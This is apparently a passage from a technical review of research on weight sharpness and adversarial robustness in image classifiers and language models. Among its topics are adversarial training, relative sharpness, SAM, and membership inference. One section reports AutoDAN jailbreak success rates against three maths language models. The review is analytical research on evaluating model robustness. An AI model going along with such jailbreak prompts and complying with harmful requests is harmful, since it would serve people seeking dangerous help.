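Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, found that sharpness behaves differently in adversarial training than in ordinary training. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, including a ResNet and a vision transformer, using all the images in every update and squared error as the loss. Ordinary training reached the edge of stability in all but one setting. In adversarial training, with both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, sharpness also rose at first, but then it oscillated with a downward trend and fell well below $2/\eta$. When they replaced the attack with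 small random perturbations that changed at every step, sharpness behaved as in ordinary training, so a changing loss alone doesn't explain the decline.

The effect also appears in a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, which predicts $b(a + z)$ for an input $z$. The only training example has an input of 0 and a target of 0, so without an attack, any solution with $ab = 0$ fits it exactly. From the starting points studied, gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$ ends near $a = 0$ with a large $b$, and the sharpness, $b^2$, is just below $2/\eta$. But $b$ is also the slope of the prediction over the input, so an attacker who can change $z$ can raise the loss of any solution with a nonzero $b$. Adversarial training therefore drives $b$ to zero. The final sharpness is of order $\eta + \epsilon^2$, which is tiny when the step size and the attack budget $\epsilon$ are small.

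In this model, flattening the loss over the input also flattens it over the weights, so there is no trade-off. This result depends on gradient descent as well as the objective. With $b = 0$, the sharpness is $(|a| + \epsilon)^2$, so equally good solutions can be arbitrarily sharp, but gradient descent happens to avoid them. The example is also unusually easy because the best prediction ignores the input, which no useful classifier can do.

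Feng and Paudice also prove that no step size fully removes the difficulty of adversarial training. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, a large step size can speed up training even though the loss sometimes rises early on. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, however, for any sufficiently large number of steps $T$, they construct a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed constant after $T$ steps, whatever the step size. If training continues forever, the loss keeps rising from time to time.

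The dataset has one example with a strong feature and $16T^4$ features smaller than the attack budget. The weights on the small features keep crossing zero, and each crossing flips the worst perturbation, as in the one-weight model. For $T = 100$, this takes 1.6 billion features, so the theorem describes an extreme case. The paper proves that the loss does go to zero on any fixed dataset that a linear model can separate even under attack, at a rate of roughly $1/t$ after $t$ steps, and that the weights approach the direction with the largest margin under attack.

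### Why the measurements disagree

Liu and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were sharper than ordinary ones, while Feng and Paudice found them less sharp. The studies differ in several ways:

| Study | Training loss | Attack recomputed as weights change? | Effect on sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada and colleagues, theorem | Cross-entropy | Yes | Rises with the budget |
| Liu and colleagues, eigenvalues | Cross-entropy | No | Rises with the budget |
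| Wu, Xia and Wang, plots | Cross-entropy | Yes | Rises late in training |
| Feng and Paudice, eigenvalues | Squared error | No | Rises, then falls below ordinary training |

The loss function could explain much of the disagreement. With cross-entropy, the curvature at a fixed attacked example contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as the model becomes confident. An ordinary network ends training confident about nearly every image, so its loss becomes flat, while an adversarially trained one still makes many errors and keeps its curvature. Squared error doesn't have this factor. If so, the ordinary networks differ between the two studies at least as much as the adversarially trained ones do. Testing this explanation would require training with both losses in the same set-up.

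The fixed attack is another possible reason. The boundary at $2/\eta$ applies to the full curvature that affects gradient descent, including the part caused by the worst point moving. Feng and Paudice's network measurements leave that part out, so the full curvature could be much closer to the boundary than their curves suggest. Their two-weight model includes it and still ends up flat, but whether real networks do the same is unknown.

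## Why flat weights protect only a small neighbourhood

An attacker changes a model's input rather than its weights, so flat weights may not stop an attack. In an ICLR 2026 paper, Walter and colleagues argue that flat weights limit how fast the loss rises around an example, but only within a small distance of it. Their experiments also show that the loss can be just as flat where the model is confidently wrong.

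### The rescaling objection

Any measure of weight sharpness has to deal with the rescaling problem from the background section. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 cuts the curvature over the first layer 100-fold and raises it 100-fold over the second, without changing the outputs. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that such rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero. An older definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. They showed that, for the ReLU networks they studied, this volume is infinite at every minimum where no layer's weights are all zero, so it can't rank these minima.

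Dinh and colleagues were writing about accuracy on new data, but their objection applies equally to robustness, because the rescaled network is exactly as easy to attack as the original.

*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed multiplying a layer's curvature by the squared length of its weights. In the example, the first layer's squared length grows 100-fold while its curvature shrinks 100-fold, so the product stays the same. Walter and colleagues call this product relative sharpness:

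$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\, \mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

Here $w$ is the weights of one layer and $H$ is the Hessian of the loss over those weights.

This answers the objection for whole layers but not for single neurons. Take a layer with two neurons, each with incoming weights of squared length 1 and a Hessian trace of 1, so that $\kappa = (1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 4$. Multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The outputs don't change, but $\kappa$ becomes $(100 + 1)(0.01 + 1) \approx 102$. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limitation in *The Uncanny Valley*. Petzka and colleagues' full measure is invariant to rescaling neurons as well as layers, but it is more complicated.

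### Relative sharpness in the last layer

Walter and colleagues measure relative sharpness in the last layer, which turns the features $\phi(x)$ computed by the rest of the network into one logit per class. With cross-entropy loss, its value for one example has a simple closed form:

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \cdot \sum_{j} p_j(1 - p_j) \cdot \|\phi(x)\|^2$$

The first factor is the squared length of the weights. The second depends on confidence: it is zero when one class has all the probability, and with two classes it peaks at 0.5 when they are equally likely. The third is the squared length of the features, because the same weight change moves the logits more when the features are large.

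For example, suppose a two-class model has a single feature with a value of 1 and last-layer weights of 1 and −1. The logits are 1 and −1, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The three factors are 2, 0.21 and 1, so $\kappa$ is 0.42.

The formula doesn't contain the correct label, so it gives the same value whether the model assigns a probability of 0.88 to the correct label or to a wrong one.

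Walter and colleagues justify using only the last layer by showing that, in ReLU networks, the curvature over each earlier layer comes from the curvature at the output. If the output curvature is zero, so is the curvature within every earlier layer. The argument doesn't cover transformers, because attention can add its own curvature. Walter and colleagues also estimated relative sharpness in four earlier layers of a WideResNet and saw the same pattern during an attack.

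### From a changed image to a higher loss

The bound extends the linear identity from the background section, in which a change to the input has the same effect as a change to the weights. It has three steps:

1. **Input to features.** An input change of length $\delta$ moves the features by at most $C\delta$, where $C$ is the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor (everything before the last layer). If the original features have length at least $r$, the relative change, $\Delta$, is at most $C\delta/r$.
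2. **Features to weights.** The new features can be written as $\phi(x) + \Delta A\phi(x)$, where $A$ is an orthogonal matrix, which changes a vector's direction but not its length. The last layer is linear, so changing its weights from $w$ to $w + \Delta wA$ has the same effect on the original features. This weight change has length $\Delta\|w\|$.
3. **Weights to loss.** At a minimum the slope is zero, so the loss rises by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^2\kappa$, plus a remainder that depends on the third derivatives.

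Together, for inputs scaled to a length of at most 1, these steps give

$$L(x') - L(x) \le \frac{C^2 \kappa}{2r^2}\,\delta^2 + \frac{k m C^6}{24 r^3}\,\delta^3$$

where $x'$ is the changed input, $k$ is the number of classes and $m$ is the number of features.

Without a limit on $C$, a tiny change to the image could move the features any distance. The features must also stay away from zero, because no change to the weights can alter the output when every feature is zero.

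The assumption of a minimum is harder to justify. Training can bring the average gradient over the dataset to zero while individual examples still have gradients. With cross-entropy, one example's gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is zero only when the right label has probability exactly 1, and then $\kappa$ is zero too. In the one-feature model, lowering the feature from 1 to 0.9 raises the loss by 0.026. The curvature term accounts for only 0.002 of that increase, and the slope for nearly all the rest.

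The bound is mainly useful for showing how the protected distance depends on sharpness. Walter and colleagues don't intend it as a tight guarantee in practice.

### Why the protected radius stops growing

Suppose the constants make the bound $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\delta^2 + 200\,\delta^3$, and the loss starts near zero. As long as it stays below $\log 2$, about 0.69, the prediction can't change. The bound then guarantees the prediction within these distances:

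| Relative sharpness $\kappa$ | Protected radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.15 |

Cutting $\kappa$ from 1,000 to 100 more than doubles the radius, but removing the last 10 adds almost nothing. This happens because $\kappa$ measures curvature at a single point. The third derivatives determine how quickly the curvature can grow farther away, and a low $\kappa$ doesn't limit them. If the loss may rise by $\epsilon$, the radius at zero sharpness is

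$$\delta = \frac{r}{C^2}\left(\frac{24\,\epsilon}{km}\right)^{1/3}$$

Walter and colleagues also give an approximate formula in which the radius grows indefinitely as $\kappa$ falls. The formula contradicts the limit they state beside it, and only the limit follows from their bound.

The bound also seems to need a correction. The weight change in the second step has length $\Delta\|w\|$, so the cubic term should contain $\|w\|^3$, but the published version omits it. This matters when the weights are large. In the one-feature model with weights of 50 and −50, $\kappa$ and the slope are both practically zero. If the feature is simply the input, moving it from 1 to −0.1 raises the loss by 10, while the published bound allows a rise of only 0.11. Restoring the missing factor divides the radius at zero sharpness by $\|w\|$. Flattening the loss by enlarging the last layer's weights therefore eventually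 shrinks the guaranteed radius.

### Flat basins with steep edges

The real protection could keep growing after the guarantee stops, because the bound may be loose. Walter and colleagues tested whether it does by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50, without retraining. They used four kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and report the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in most detail.

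A weak PGD attack took 25 steps of 0.001 within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.025, and the original network kept 90.3% accuracy under it. With larger factors, the total rise in loss along the attack's path shrank towards zero for most images. For one image, the loss rose steadily from the first step at a factor of 0.5, but at a factor of 50 it stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose sharply.

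The one-feature model shows the same pattern. The right answer is the first class, and the attacker lowers the feature from 1:

| Feature value | Prediction | Loss, factor 1 | Loss, factor 5 | Loss, factor 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | Right | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | Right | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 0 | Tied | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −0.1 | Wrong | 0.80 | 1.31 | 10.00 |
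| −0.5 | Wrong | 1.31 | 5.01 | 50.00 |

A larger factor makes the flat basin wider and its edge steeper, but the basin can grow only as far as the decision boundary, which is always at zero.

Images with lower relative sharpness in the original network tended to have wider basins, though the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. Walter and colleagues see this as evidence that flatness increases robustness within a limited radius. But the network usually classifies low-sharpness images confidently, so their basins may be wider simply because these images lie farther from the decision boundary.

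An adversarially trained ResNet-18 is a better test because its boundaries have moved. Attacking it required 20 times the $\ell_2$ budget, and its basins were about 20 times as wide. Yet it was slightly sharper than the ordinary network as measured by the trace of the last-layer Hessian, which was 1.0 compared with 0.6. Walter and colleagues attribute this to the robust network's lower confidence.

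Walter and colleagues claim that robustness beyond a small neighbourhood requires a loss that curves sharply away from the data. The bound doesn't prove this, because it gives only an upper limit on how fast the loss can rise. The path argument doesn't prove it either, since the scores of Yang and colleagues' distance-based classifier change gradually between well-separated classes. The steep edges in the scaling experiment come from multiplying the logits by a large number.

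### Confident errors are flat too

In another experiment, Walter and colleagues kept the weights fixed and measured relative sharpness at every step of a standard PGD attack, with ten steps and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Sharpness rose and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept climbing until it levelled off. They call the region at the end an "uncanny valley" because the loss there is very flat over the weights even though the prediction is wrong.

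The closed form explains most of this. With two classes, the confidence factor is 0.02 when the right label has a probability of 0.99. It rises to 0.5 at the decision boundary, then falls back to 0.02 when the right label has a probability of 0.01. Meanwhile, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.69 to 4.6. If the length of the features doesn't change much, relative sharpness peaks near the boundary and is low on both sides of it.

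All four architectures in the 2024 study showed this pattern on CIFAR-10, and sharpness started to fall around the third step. On CIFAR-100, the unaltered images were already in fairly sharp regions, but the attacks still ended in flat ones.

The 2024 study also attacked WideResNets that had been adversarially trained with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. As the training budget grew, sharpness peaked later in the attack. For models trained with budgets above 5/255, an attack with a budget of 12/255 left the images in sharp regions, but one of 24/255 reached flat regions again. Adversarial training had moved the confident errors farther from the data without removing them.

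The pattern was weaker in three language models from 2023, under an attack that changes a prompt to make the model give a harmful reply. For Vicuna, average sharpness rose and then slowly fell. It fell less for Guanaco and stayed comparatively high for Llama 2. Individual prompts still showed a rise and fall in every model. Walter and colleagues suspect that stronger attacks would reach flatter regions, but they didn't test this.

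Attacked images often have unusual sharpness, so sharpness might help detect them. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, Walter and colleagues used a single threshold to separate unaltered images from attacked ones with 92% accuracy. An attacker who knows about the threshold could probably avoid it, though. Sharpness falls from its peak almost to zero after the prediction changes, so on the way it should pass through values normal for unaltered images.

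### Lower sharpness with the same boundaries

The one-feature model also shows how little relative sharpness has to do with changes in the prediction. Its logits are 1 and −1, a gap of 2. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 5 raises the gap to 10 and has these effects:

| Quantity | Original weights | Weights times 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the weights | 2 | 50 |
| Confidence factor | 0.21 | 0.000091 |
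| Squared length of the features | 1 | 1 |
| Relative sharpness | 0.42 | 0.0045 |
| Feature value where the prediction changes | 0 | 0 |

Relative sharpness falls about 93-fold. The weights' squared length grows 25-fold, but the confidence factor shrinks about 2,300-fold. As with any scaling of all the logits by the same positive number, every decision boundary stays where it was. (If the last layer has a bias term, it must be multiplied too.)

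Shrinking the weights can also lower relative sharpness. Multiplying them by 0.25 reduces it about sevenfold in this model, because the weight norm shrinks faster than the confidence factor grows. With two classes, relative sharpness is highest at a logit gap of about 2.4 and falls on either side, so a low value can come from very high or very low confidence.

Enlarging only the last layer keeps the predicted labels but changes the probabilities, whereas the rescaling Dinh and colleagues described leaves every probability unchanged. Multiplying the Hessian's size by the squared weight length corrects for their rescaling. It can't correct for enlarging the last layer, because the confidence factor shrinks exponentially while the squared weight length grows only quadratically. Any measure that multiplies a power of the weights' length by a positive power of the Hessian's size fails for the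 same reason.

Changing the loss function doesn't necessarily help either. Walter and colleagues prove that for squared error on the probabilities and for some versions of focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy, the curvature over the weights also disappears as confidence in the right label grows. Their proof doesn't cover soft labels.

Enlarging the logits also causes gradient masking, as it did in Croce and Hein's tests. When Walter and colleagues increased the scaling factor from 1 to 100, a ResNet-18's accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 0% to 93%, the same as its accuracy on unaltered images. Yet the scaled networks misclassified every attack image made for the original network.

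Low relative sharpness can therefore support a claim about predictions only near an example that the model already classifies correctly with low loss, and only with limits on the feature extractor and the size of the weights. It can't show how far away the decision boundary is or whether the model's prediction is correct. The distance to the boundary depends on the logit gap and on how quickly changes to the input can close it. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 5 makes the gap five times larger but also makes it close five times faster, so the distance stays the same.

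## Measured links between sharpness and attack success

Weight sharpness could be a useful warning sign if the sharper of two models is usually easier to attack, even though sharpness doesn't determine how far an image lies from the decision boundary.

### Sharpness across 74 robust networks

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, looked for this pattern in 74 ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Nearly all had a training budget of 8/255, but they differed in choices such as loss function, data augmentation and optimiser settings.

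Their main measure is the average rise in the adversarial loss when the weights change at random:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(w + v;\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big] - \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(w;\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

In each layer, the random change $v$ can be up to half as long as the layer's weights. PGD attacks every image again after each change, and the measure is an average over ten changes. Because the limit on $v$ is relative to the size of the weights, rescaling the layers has almost no effect on the measure. When Stutz and colleagues doubled the weights of layers whose scale doesn't affect the predictions, it rose only from 1.21 to 1.27, while the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian fell from 1,990 to 505.

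A worst-case version uses the weight change and image perturbations that together raise the loss most. The weight change is limited to well under 1% of the length of each layer's weight vector, since the loss rises much faster in adversarial directions. Stutz and colleagues call both measures "flatness", but higher values mean a sharper loss.

They then compared sharpness with the networks' adversarial loss on test images:

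| Sharpness measure | Correlation with adversarial loss |
|---|---|
| Adversarial loss, random weight changes | 0.85 |
| Adversarial loss, worst-case weight changes | 0.54 |
| Clean loss, random weight changes | 0.27 |

The strong correlation depends on measuring the sharpness of the adversarial loss. The sharpness of the clean loss, measured on unaltered images, explains only about 7% of the variation.

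Adversarial loss can also fall substantially without much gain in robust accuracy. With ten classes, a model that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.3. Above that level, lowering the loss mostly makes wrong answers less confident. Label smoothing, a form of soft labels, cut the adversarial loss from 3.91 to 2.12 and sharpness under random changes from 1.22 to 0.65, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 37.2% to 38.8%. Stutz and colleagues report that sharpness is still linked to robust accuracy, but their correlation of 0.85 is for the loss.

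### How much of the link is robust overfitting

Most of these networks were trained to the end of a fixed schedule, so many had passed their peak robustness. The table shows 19 networks that Stutz and colleagues selected, grouped by final robust accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy of the same training methods with early stopping.

| Final robust accuracy | Networks | Average | Sharpness, random changes | Sharpness, worst case | Average with early stopping |
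|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 43% | 7 | 45.7% | 0.40 | 2.0 | 46.4% |
| 40% to 43% | 5 | 41.3% | 0.69 | 2.9 | 44.0% |
| 40% or below | 7 | 39.0% | 1.21 | 4.7 | 45.6% |

The best and worst groups are 6.7 percentage points apart at the end of training, but only 0.8 points apart with early stopping. Sharpness in these networks therefore mostly reflects how much each one has overfitted. This agrees with the paper's other results, where sharpness rises as robust overfitting sets in and early stopping gives flatter networks. But it also means that final sharpness is a poor predictor of the best robustness a training method can reach.

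The 74 networks also include exceptions. Training on batches of 8 images instead of 128 raised robust accuracy from 37.2% to 41.8%, but it also raised sharpness under random changes from 1.22 to 1.55 and nearly doubled worst-case sharpness.

Stutz and colleagues also measured eight published models from RobustBench. These were flatter and more robust than most of their own models, which they count as confirmation that flatness and robustness are linked. Within the eight, however, the sharper models tend to be more robust. The most robust model, with 59.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, was also the sharpest under random weight changes, at 0.70. The flattest, at 0.08, reached 54.2%. Its average loss on unaltered images was 1.84, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.16 for the right label, so its flatness may largely reflect low confidence. Eight models with different architectures and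 training data can't establish a reverse trend, but they show that such differences can easily hide the original one.

### Flattening the weights without any attacks

SAM offers a more direct test because it deliberately changes weight sharpness and trains only on unaltered images. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, compared SAM with ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-100. In the table, $\rho$ is the size of SAM's neighbourhood around the weights, and the last three columns give robust accuracy at small attack budgets.

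| Training | Unaltered images | $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | $\ell_2$, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 21.2% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.1$ | 78.0% | 19.6% | 3.0% | 27.2% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 78.7% | 28.3% | 6.5% | 36.2% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ budget 16/255 | 74.8% | 52.8% | 31.4% | 57.7% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ budget 1/255 | 73.1% | 60.4% | 46.6% | 61.5% |
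| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 60.4% | 55.1% | 50.4% | 54.3% |

Robust accuracy rises steadily with $\rho$, so the size of the weight perturbation seems to matter. SAM is the only method in the table that improves accuracy on unaltered images.

The gain disappears quickly as the perturbation budget grows. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at the standard budget of 8/255, so the best SAM network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 can't exceed 6.5% and is probably close to zero. Adversarial training reached 25.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255 in Li and Spratling's CIFAR-100 tests.

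A stronger attack also reduces the gain at small budgets. Zhang and colleagues later tested a SAM network with AutoAttack, and it kept 25.4% accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255, compared with 36.2% in the table. Both results may come from the same network, since accuracy on unaltered images was 78.7% in each case. If so, the earlier evaluation overstated the network's robustness by about 11 percentage points.

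Both papers suggest SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when accuracy on unaltered images matters more than robustness. But adversarial training with a very small budget is also a strong alternative. A model trained this way with an $\ell_2$ budget of 16/255 was only 2.1 points less accurate on unaltered images than one trained ordinarily, and its robust accuracy at 2/255 was 31.4%, nearly five times that of SAM.

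### Why SAM might help a little

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple dataset modelled on one by Tsipras and colleagues (2018). Like the dataset in Tramèr and Boneh's proof, it has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability $p$, and $n$ weak ones with a mean of $\eta$ in the direction of the label. They compare the weight on the strong feature with the total weight on the weak ones. For ordinary training, the best ratio is

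$$R = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1 - p)}{2n\eta}$$

A higher ratio $R$ makes the model more robust to small perturbations. Adversarial training with budget $\epsilon$ multiplies $R$ by $\eta/(\eta - \epsilon)$, so a budget of half the mean, $\eta/2$, doubles it. SAM with a small neighbourhood $\rho$ multiplies $R$ by only about $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\rho^2$. At $\rho = 0.1$, that is an increase of 0.7%, which adversarial training achieves with a budget of $\eta/151$.

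This agrees with the small measured gains, but the explanation concerns the features the model uses. SAM could make a network rely on stronger features and also flatten its loss over the weights, without the flatness itself making the network harder to attack. It is also unclear whether flatness itself contributes to the gains from adversarial weight perturbation, which hold at standard attack budgets because the method also trains on attacked images.

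### Cheaper training in eight pairs of vision models

*No Free Efficiency* pairs image classifiers that have nearly equal accuracy but needed different amounts of task-specific data. Liu and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds.

Four pairs of models differ in their training data, which was selected using KNN-Shapley. This method scores each training image by how much it helps a simple classifier that compares images with their nearest neighbours. In each pair, one model trains on a small set of high-scoring images and the other on a larger set of low-scoring images. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the sets had 1,180 and 5,000 images, and both models reached about 48% accuracy.

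The other four pairs differ in pre-training. In each pair, one model starts from public weights trained on ImageNet, and the other starts from random weights and needs more images to catch up. The difference was largest for Swin, a vision transformer, which needed 180 CIFAR-10 images with pre-training and 28,000 without.

Liu and colleagues measured sharpness by taking five uphill steps over the weights and recording the rise in the clean loss on test images. Their PGD attack took 40 steps with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The PGD score is how many of the 40 successive images the model still classified correctly, on average, so higher is better. The attack continues after the first error, so the score isn't exactly the number of steps before the model fails.

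The last column is for membership inference, a privacy attack that predicts whether an image was in the training set. It gives the share of training images the attack identified at a 0.1% false alarm rate. Random guessing would identify 0.1%. In each cell, the first number is for the model that took more compute, and the second is for the one that took less.

| Pair | Sharpness | PGD score | Membership inference |
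|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, CIFAR-10 | 0.041, 0.059 | 3.85, 1.33 | 0.11%, 0.16% |
| Selection, CIFAR-10 with Swin | 0.017, 0.019 | 0.70, 0.18 | 0.09%, 0.30% |
| Selection, TinyImageNet | 0.055, 0.060 | 20.89, 10.46 | 0.10%, 0.27% |
| Selection, PubFig83 (faces) | 0.123, 0.148 | 2.34, 1.30 | 0.32%, 1.51% |
| Pre-training, CIFAR-10 | 0.031, 0.133 | 3.58, 1.00 | 0.05%, 0.21% |
| Pre-training, CIFAR-10 with Swin | 0.001, 0.037 | 3.22, 0.11 | 0.11%, 0.54% |
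| Pre-training, TinyImageNet | 0.051, 0.120 | 14.03, 3.64 | 0.14%, 0.67% |
| Pre-training, PubFig83 (faces) | 0.135, 0.255 | 1.83, 0.41 | 0.01%, 0.37% |

In all eight pairs, the more efficiently trained model was sharper over the weights, had a lower PGD score and revealed more about its training data. The differences in sharpness were much clearer for pre-training than for data selection. For the first pair in the table, the standard deviation across seeds was about 0.014 for each model, nearly as large as the difference of 0.018 between them.

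The membership results are consistent in direction, but the effects are small. Even against the most exposed model, the attack identified only about 1.5% of the training images at this threshold. The PubFig83 test set has only 830 images, so a 0.1% false-alarm rate allows less than one false alarm, and the threshold depends on a few extreme images.

Some PGD scores also look surprisingly high. None of these models had adversarial training, and ordinary networks usually lose almost all their accuracy under PGD at 8/255, as they did in the CURE experiments. Yet a TinyImageNet network trained on the full dataset scored 36.9 out of 40. PGD was probably failing on many images, so the scores may partly reflect gradient masking, which AutoAttack could help check. The models trained with less compute were usually more overconfident, which tends to make masking worse, so masking probably isn't why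 they scored lower.

### Copying and pruning the same models

Liu and colleagues also tested model stealing, where an attacker queries a model and trains a copy on its outputs. Models trained on high-scoring images were easier to copy. Pre-trained models were harder to copy when the copy started from random weights, but easier when it started from the same public weights as the target. On CIFAR-10, a copy that started from those public weights reached 67.3% accuracy when the target was pre-trained and 65.2% when it wasn't.

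In another experiment, they removed the smallest half of the weights in each layer. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 13.9 points for the model trained on high-scoring images and by 3.2 for the other. On TinyImageNet, it fell by 17.3 and 1.6 points. Pruning changes the weights a lot, so these results support the claim that the models trained on high-scoring images are more sensitive to weight changes, without relying on the small differences in measured sharpness.

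Liu and colleagues estimated how many independent directions the features of the last hidden layer vary in. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, data selection reduced this number from 28.5 to 10.8, while pre-training increased it from 14.3 to 25.1. Both made the models easier to attack, so having fewer feature directions can't be the common explanation. Greater sharpness could still be, since sharpness increased in both cases.

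### Three language models

The language-model experiments compare three existing seven-billion-parameter mathematics models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was trained conventionally, which includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers. SimpleRL and PRIME were trained with cheaper "zero RL" methods, which Liu and colleagues describe as skipping that stage and starting reinforcement learning directly from a base model.

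The team measured sharpness over the weights on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on MATH 500, a harder set. They tested robustness with maths problems reworded to cause mistakes. They also tested each model against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with a harmful request. They generated these for 520 harmful requests using AutoDAN, which evolves a population of prompts over up to 100 rounds.

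| Measure | Instruct | SimpleRL | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Sharpness, MATH 500 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy, original problems | 99.5% | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Accuracy, reworded problems | 89.3% | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| Jailbreak success rate | 91.9% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Average rounds to a successful jailbreak | 4.32 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Average maths score | 56.1 | 53.9 | 53.7 |
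| Average maths score after training on film reviews | 55.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |

SimpleRL and PRIME were sharper and more vulnerable than the Instruct model on every test in the table. They complied with almost every harmful request, and their low average number of rounds means that the initial prompts usually succeeded. But the Instruct model also complied with 91.9% of requests, so its flatter loss gave it little protection.

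Membership inference gave conflicting results. The attack worked better on the Instruct model when it used the probability of the reference answer, but better on SimpleRL when it used the model's confidence in its own answer. A third method, based on the least likely words in the reference answer, identified 3 of the 339 presumed training examples (0.89%) for Instruct and 6 (1.77%) for SimpleRL, a difference of only three examples.

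Liu and colleagues also compared the 32-billion-parameter versions of Instruct and SimpleRL and found a similar pattern in most tests. Training on film reviews lowered the average maths score from 61.5 to 58.2 for Instruct and from 58.0 to 43.6 for SimpleRL. They report sharpness only for the smaller models, so these results don't add evidence about sharpness.

### Whether sharpness causes the weakness

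Liu and colleagues observed sharpness but didn't manipulate it. In every vision pair, the model that took fewer resources to train was also trained on fewer images from the task, and training a robust classifier can take far more data than training an accurate one. A small set of easy, typical images may also leave the decision boundary badly placed between classes. Either could make a model easier to attack, even if it doesn't make the loss sharper.

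They also measured sharpness with the same limit on the weight change for every model, whereas Stutz and colleagues set the limit relative to the size of the weights. A fixed limit can make a model with smaller weights look sharper. This matters most for the pre-training pairs, where the two models start from very different weights.

The measure includes slope as well as curvature. On test images that a model gets wrong with high confidence, the slope of the loss with respect to the scores is close to its maximum, so an overconfident model can look sharp by this measure and flat by relative sharpness. The models that needed less compute were usually more overconfident, so some of their extra sharpness may only reflect their confidence. Stutz and colleagues, whose networks were all adversarially trained, found no clear relationship between adversarial loss and the worst-case sharpness of the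 clean loss.

The link within pairs also doesn't extend to comparisons between architectures. In the data-selection experiments on CIFAR-10, the Swin model had a sharpness of 0.017 and a PGD score of 0.70. The ResNet-18 was more than three times as sharp, at 0.059, but had a higher PGD score of 1.33. The models also differ in accuracy, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it rules out using a single sharpness value as a safety threshold.

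An exception occurs even within one architecture and dataset. A PubFig83 model trained on 3,000 high-scoring images had a sharpness of 0.130, compared with 0.155 for a model trained on the full dataset. The flatter model had the lower PGD score, 1.27 compared with 3.32. It was also 11 points less accurate on unaltered images, so this comparison isn't matched either.

Among the language models, sharpness doesn't reliably predict even the effect of changing the weights. SimpleRL was the sharpest, but its average maths score fell by only 6.3 points after training on film reviews, while PRIME's fell by 32.9. SimpleRL's average score also fell less when Liu and colleagues rounded the weights to four bits to save memory, by 2.1 points compared with 5.9 for PRIME.

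The three models also differ in the rest of their training, including their data and rewards. Liu and colleagues say that both cheaper models began from the same mathematical base model as Instruct, but the SimpleRL checkpoint, Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, appears from its name to have started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and colleagues think the sharper loss may come from leaving out a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, but they didn't test this separately. For the language models, they claim only an association with the cheaper training methods.

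A more convincing test would vary only the sharpness, with the same training data and starting weights, for example by training the cheaper vision models with different SAM neighbourhoods. If sharpness is the cause, their PGD scores should approach those of the costlier models as the loss becomes flatter. The SAM results on CIFAR-100 suggest that robustness would improve at small perturbation budgets, but give no reason to expect much improvement at 8/255.

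### Sharper models that perform better

*A Function Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that image classifiers trained with SAM, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation often ended in sharper minima than classifiers trained without them. The sharper models could still be more accurate, better calibrated and more robust. The paper argues that sharpness depends on the function a model has learned, and that a more complex function can need a sharper minimum.

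This seems to contradict Stutz and colleagues, whose networks became flatter with stronger weight decay or augmentation. But they measured the adversarial loss of adversarially trained networks. On the ordinary loss, a network without regularisation can look flat just because it is very confident. Whatever the explanation, two models' sharpness is a poor guide to their relative robustness unless they were trained in similar ways and have similar confidence.

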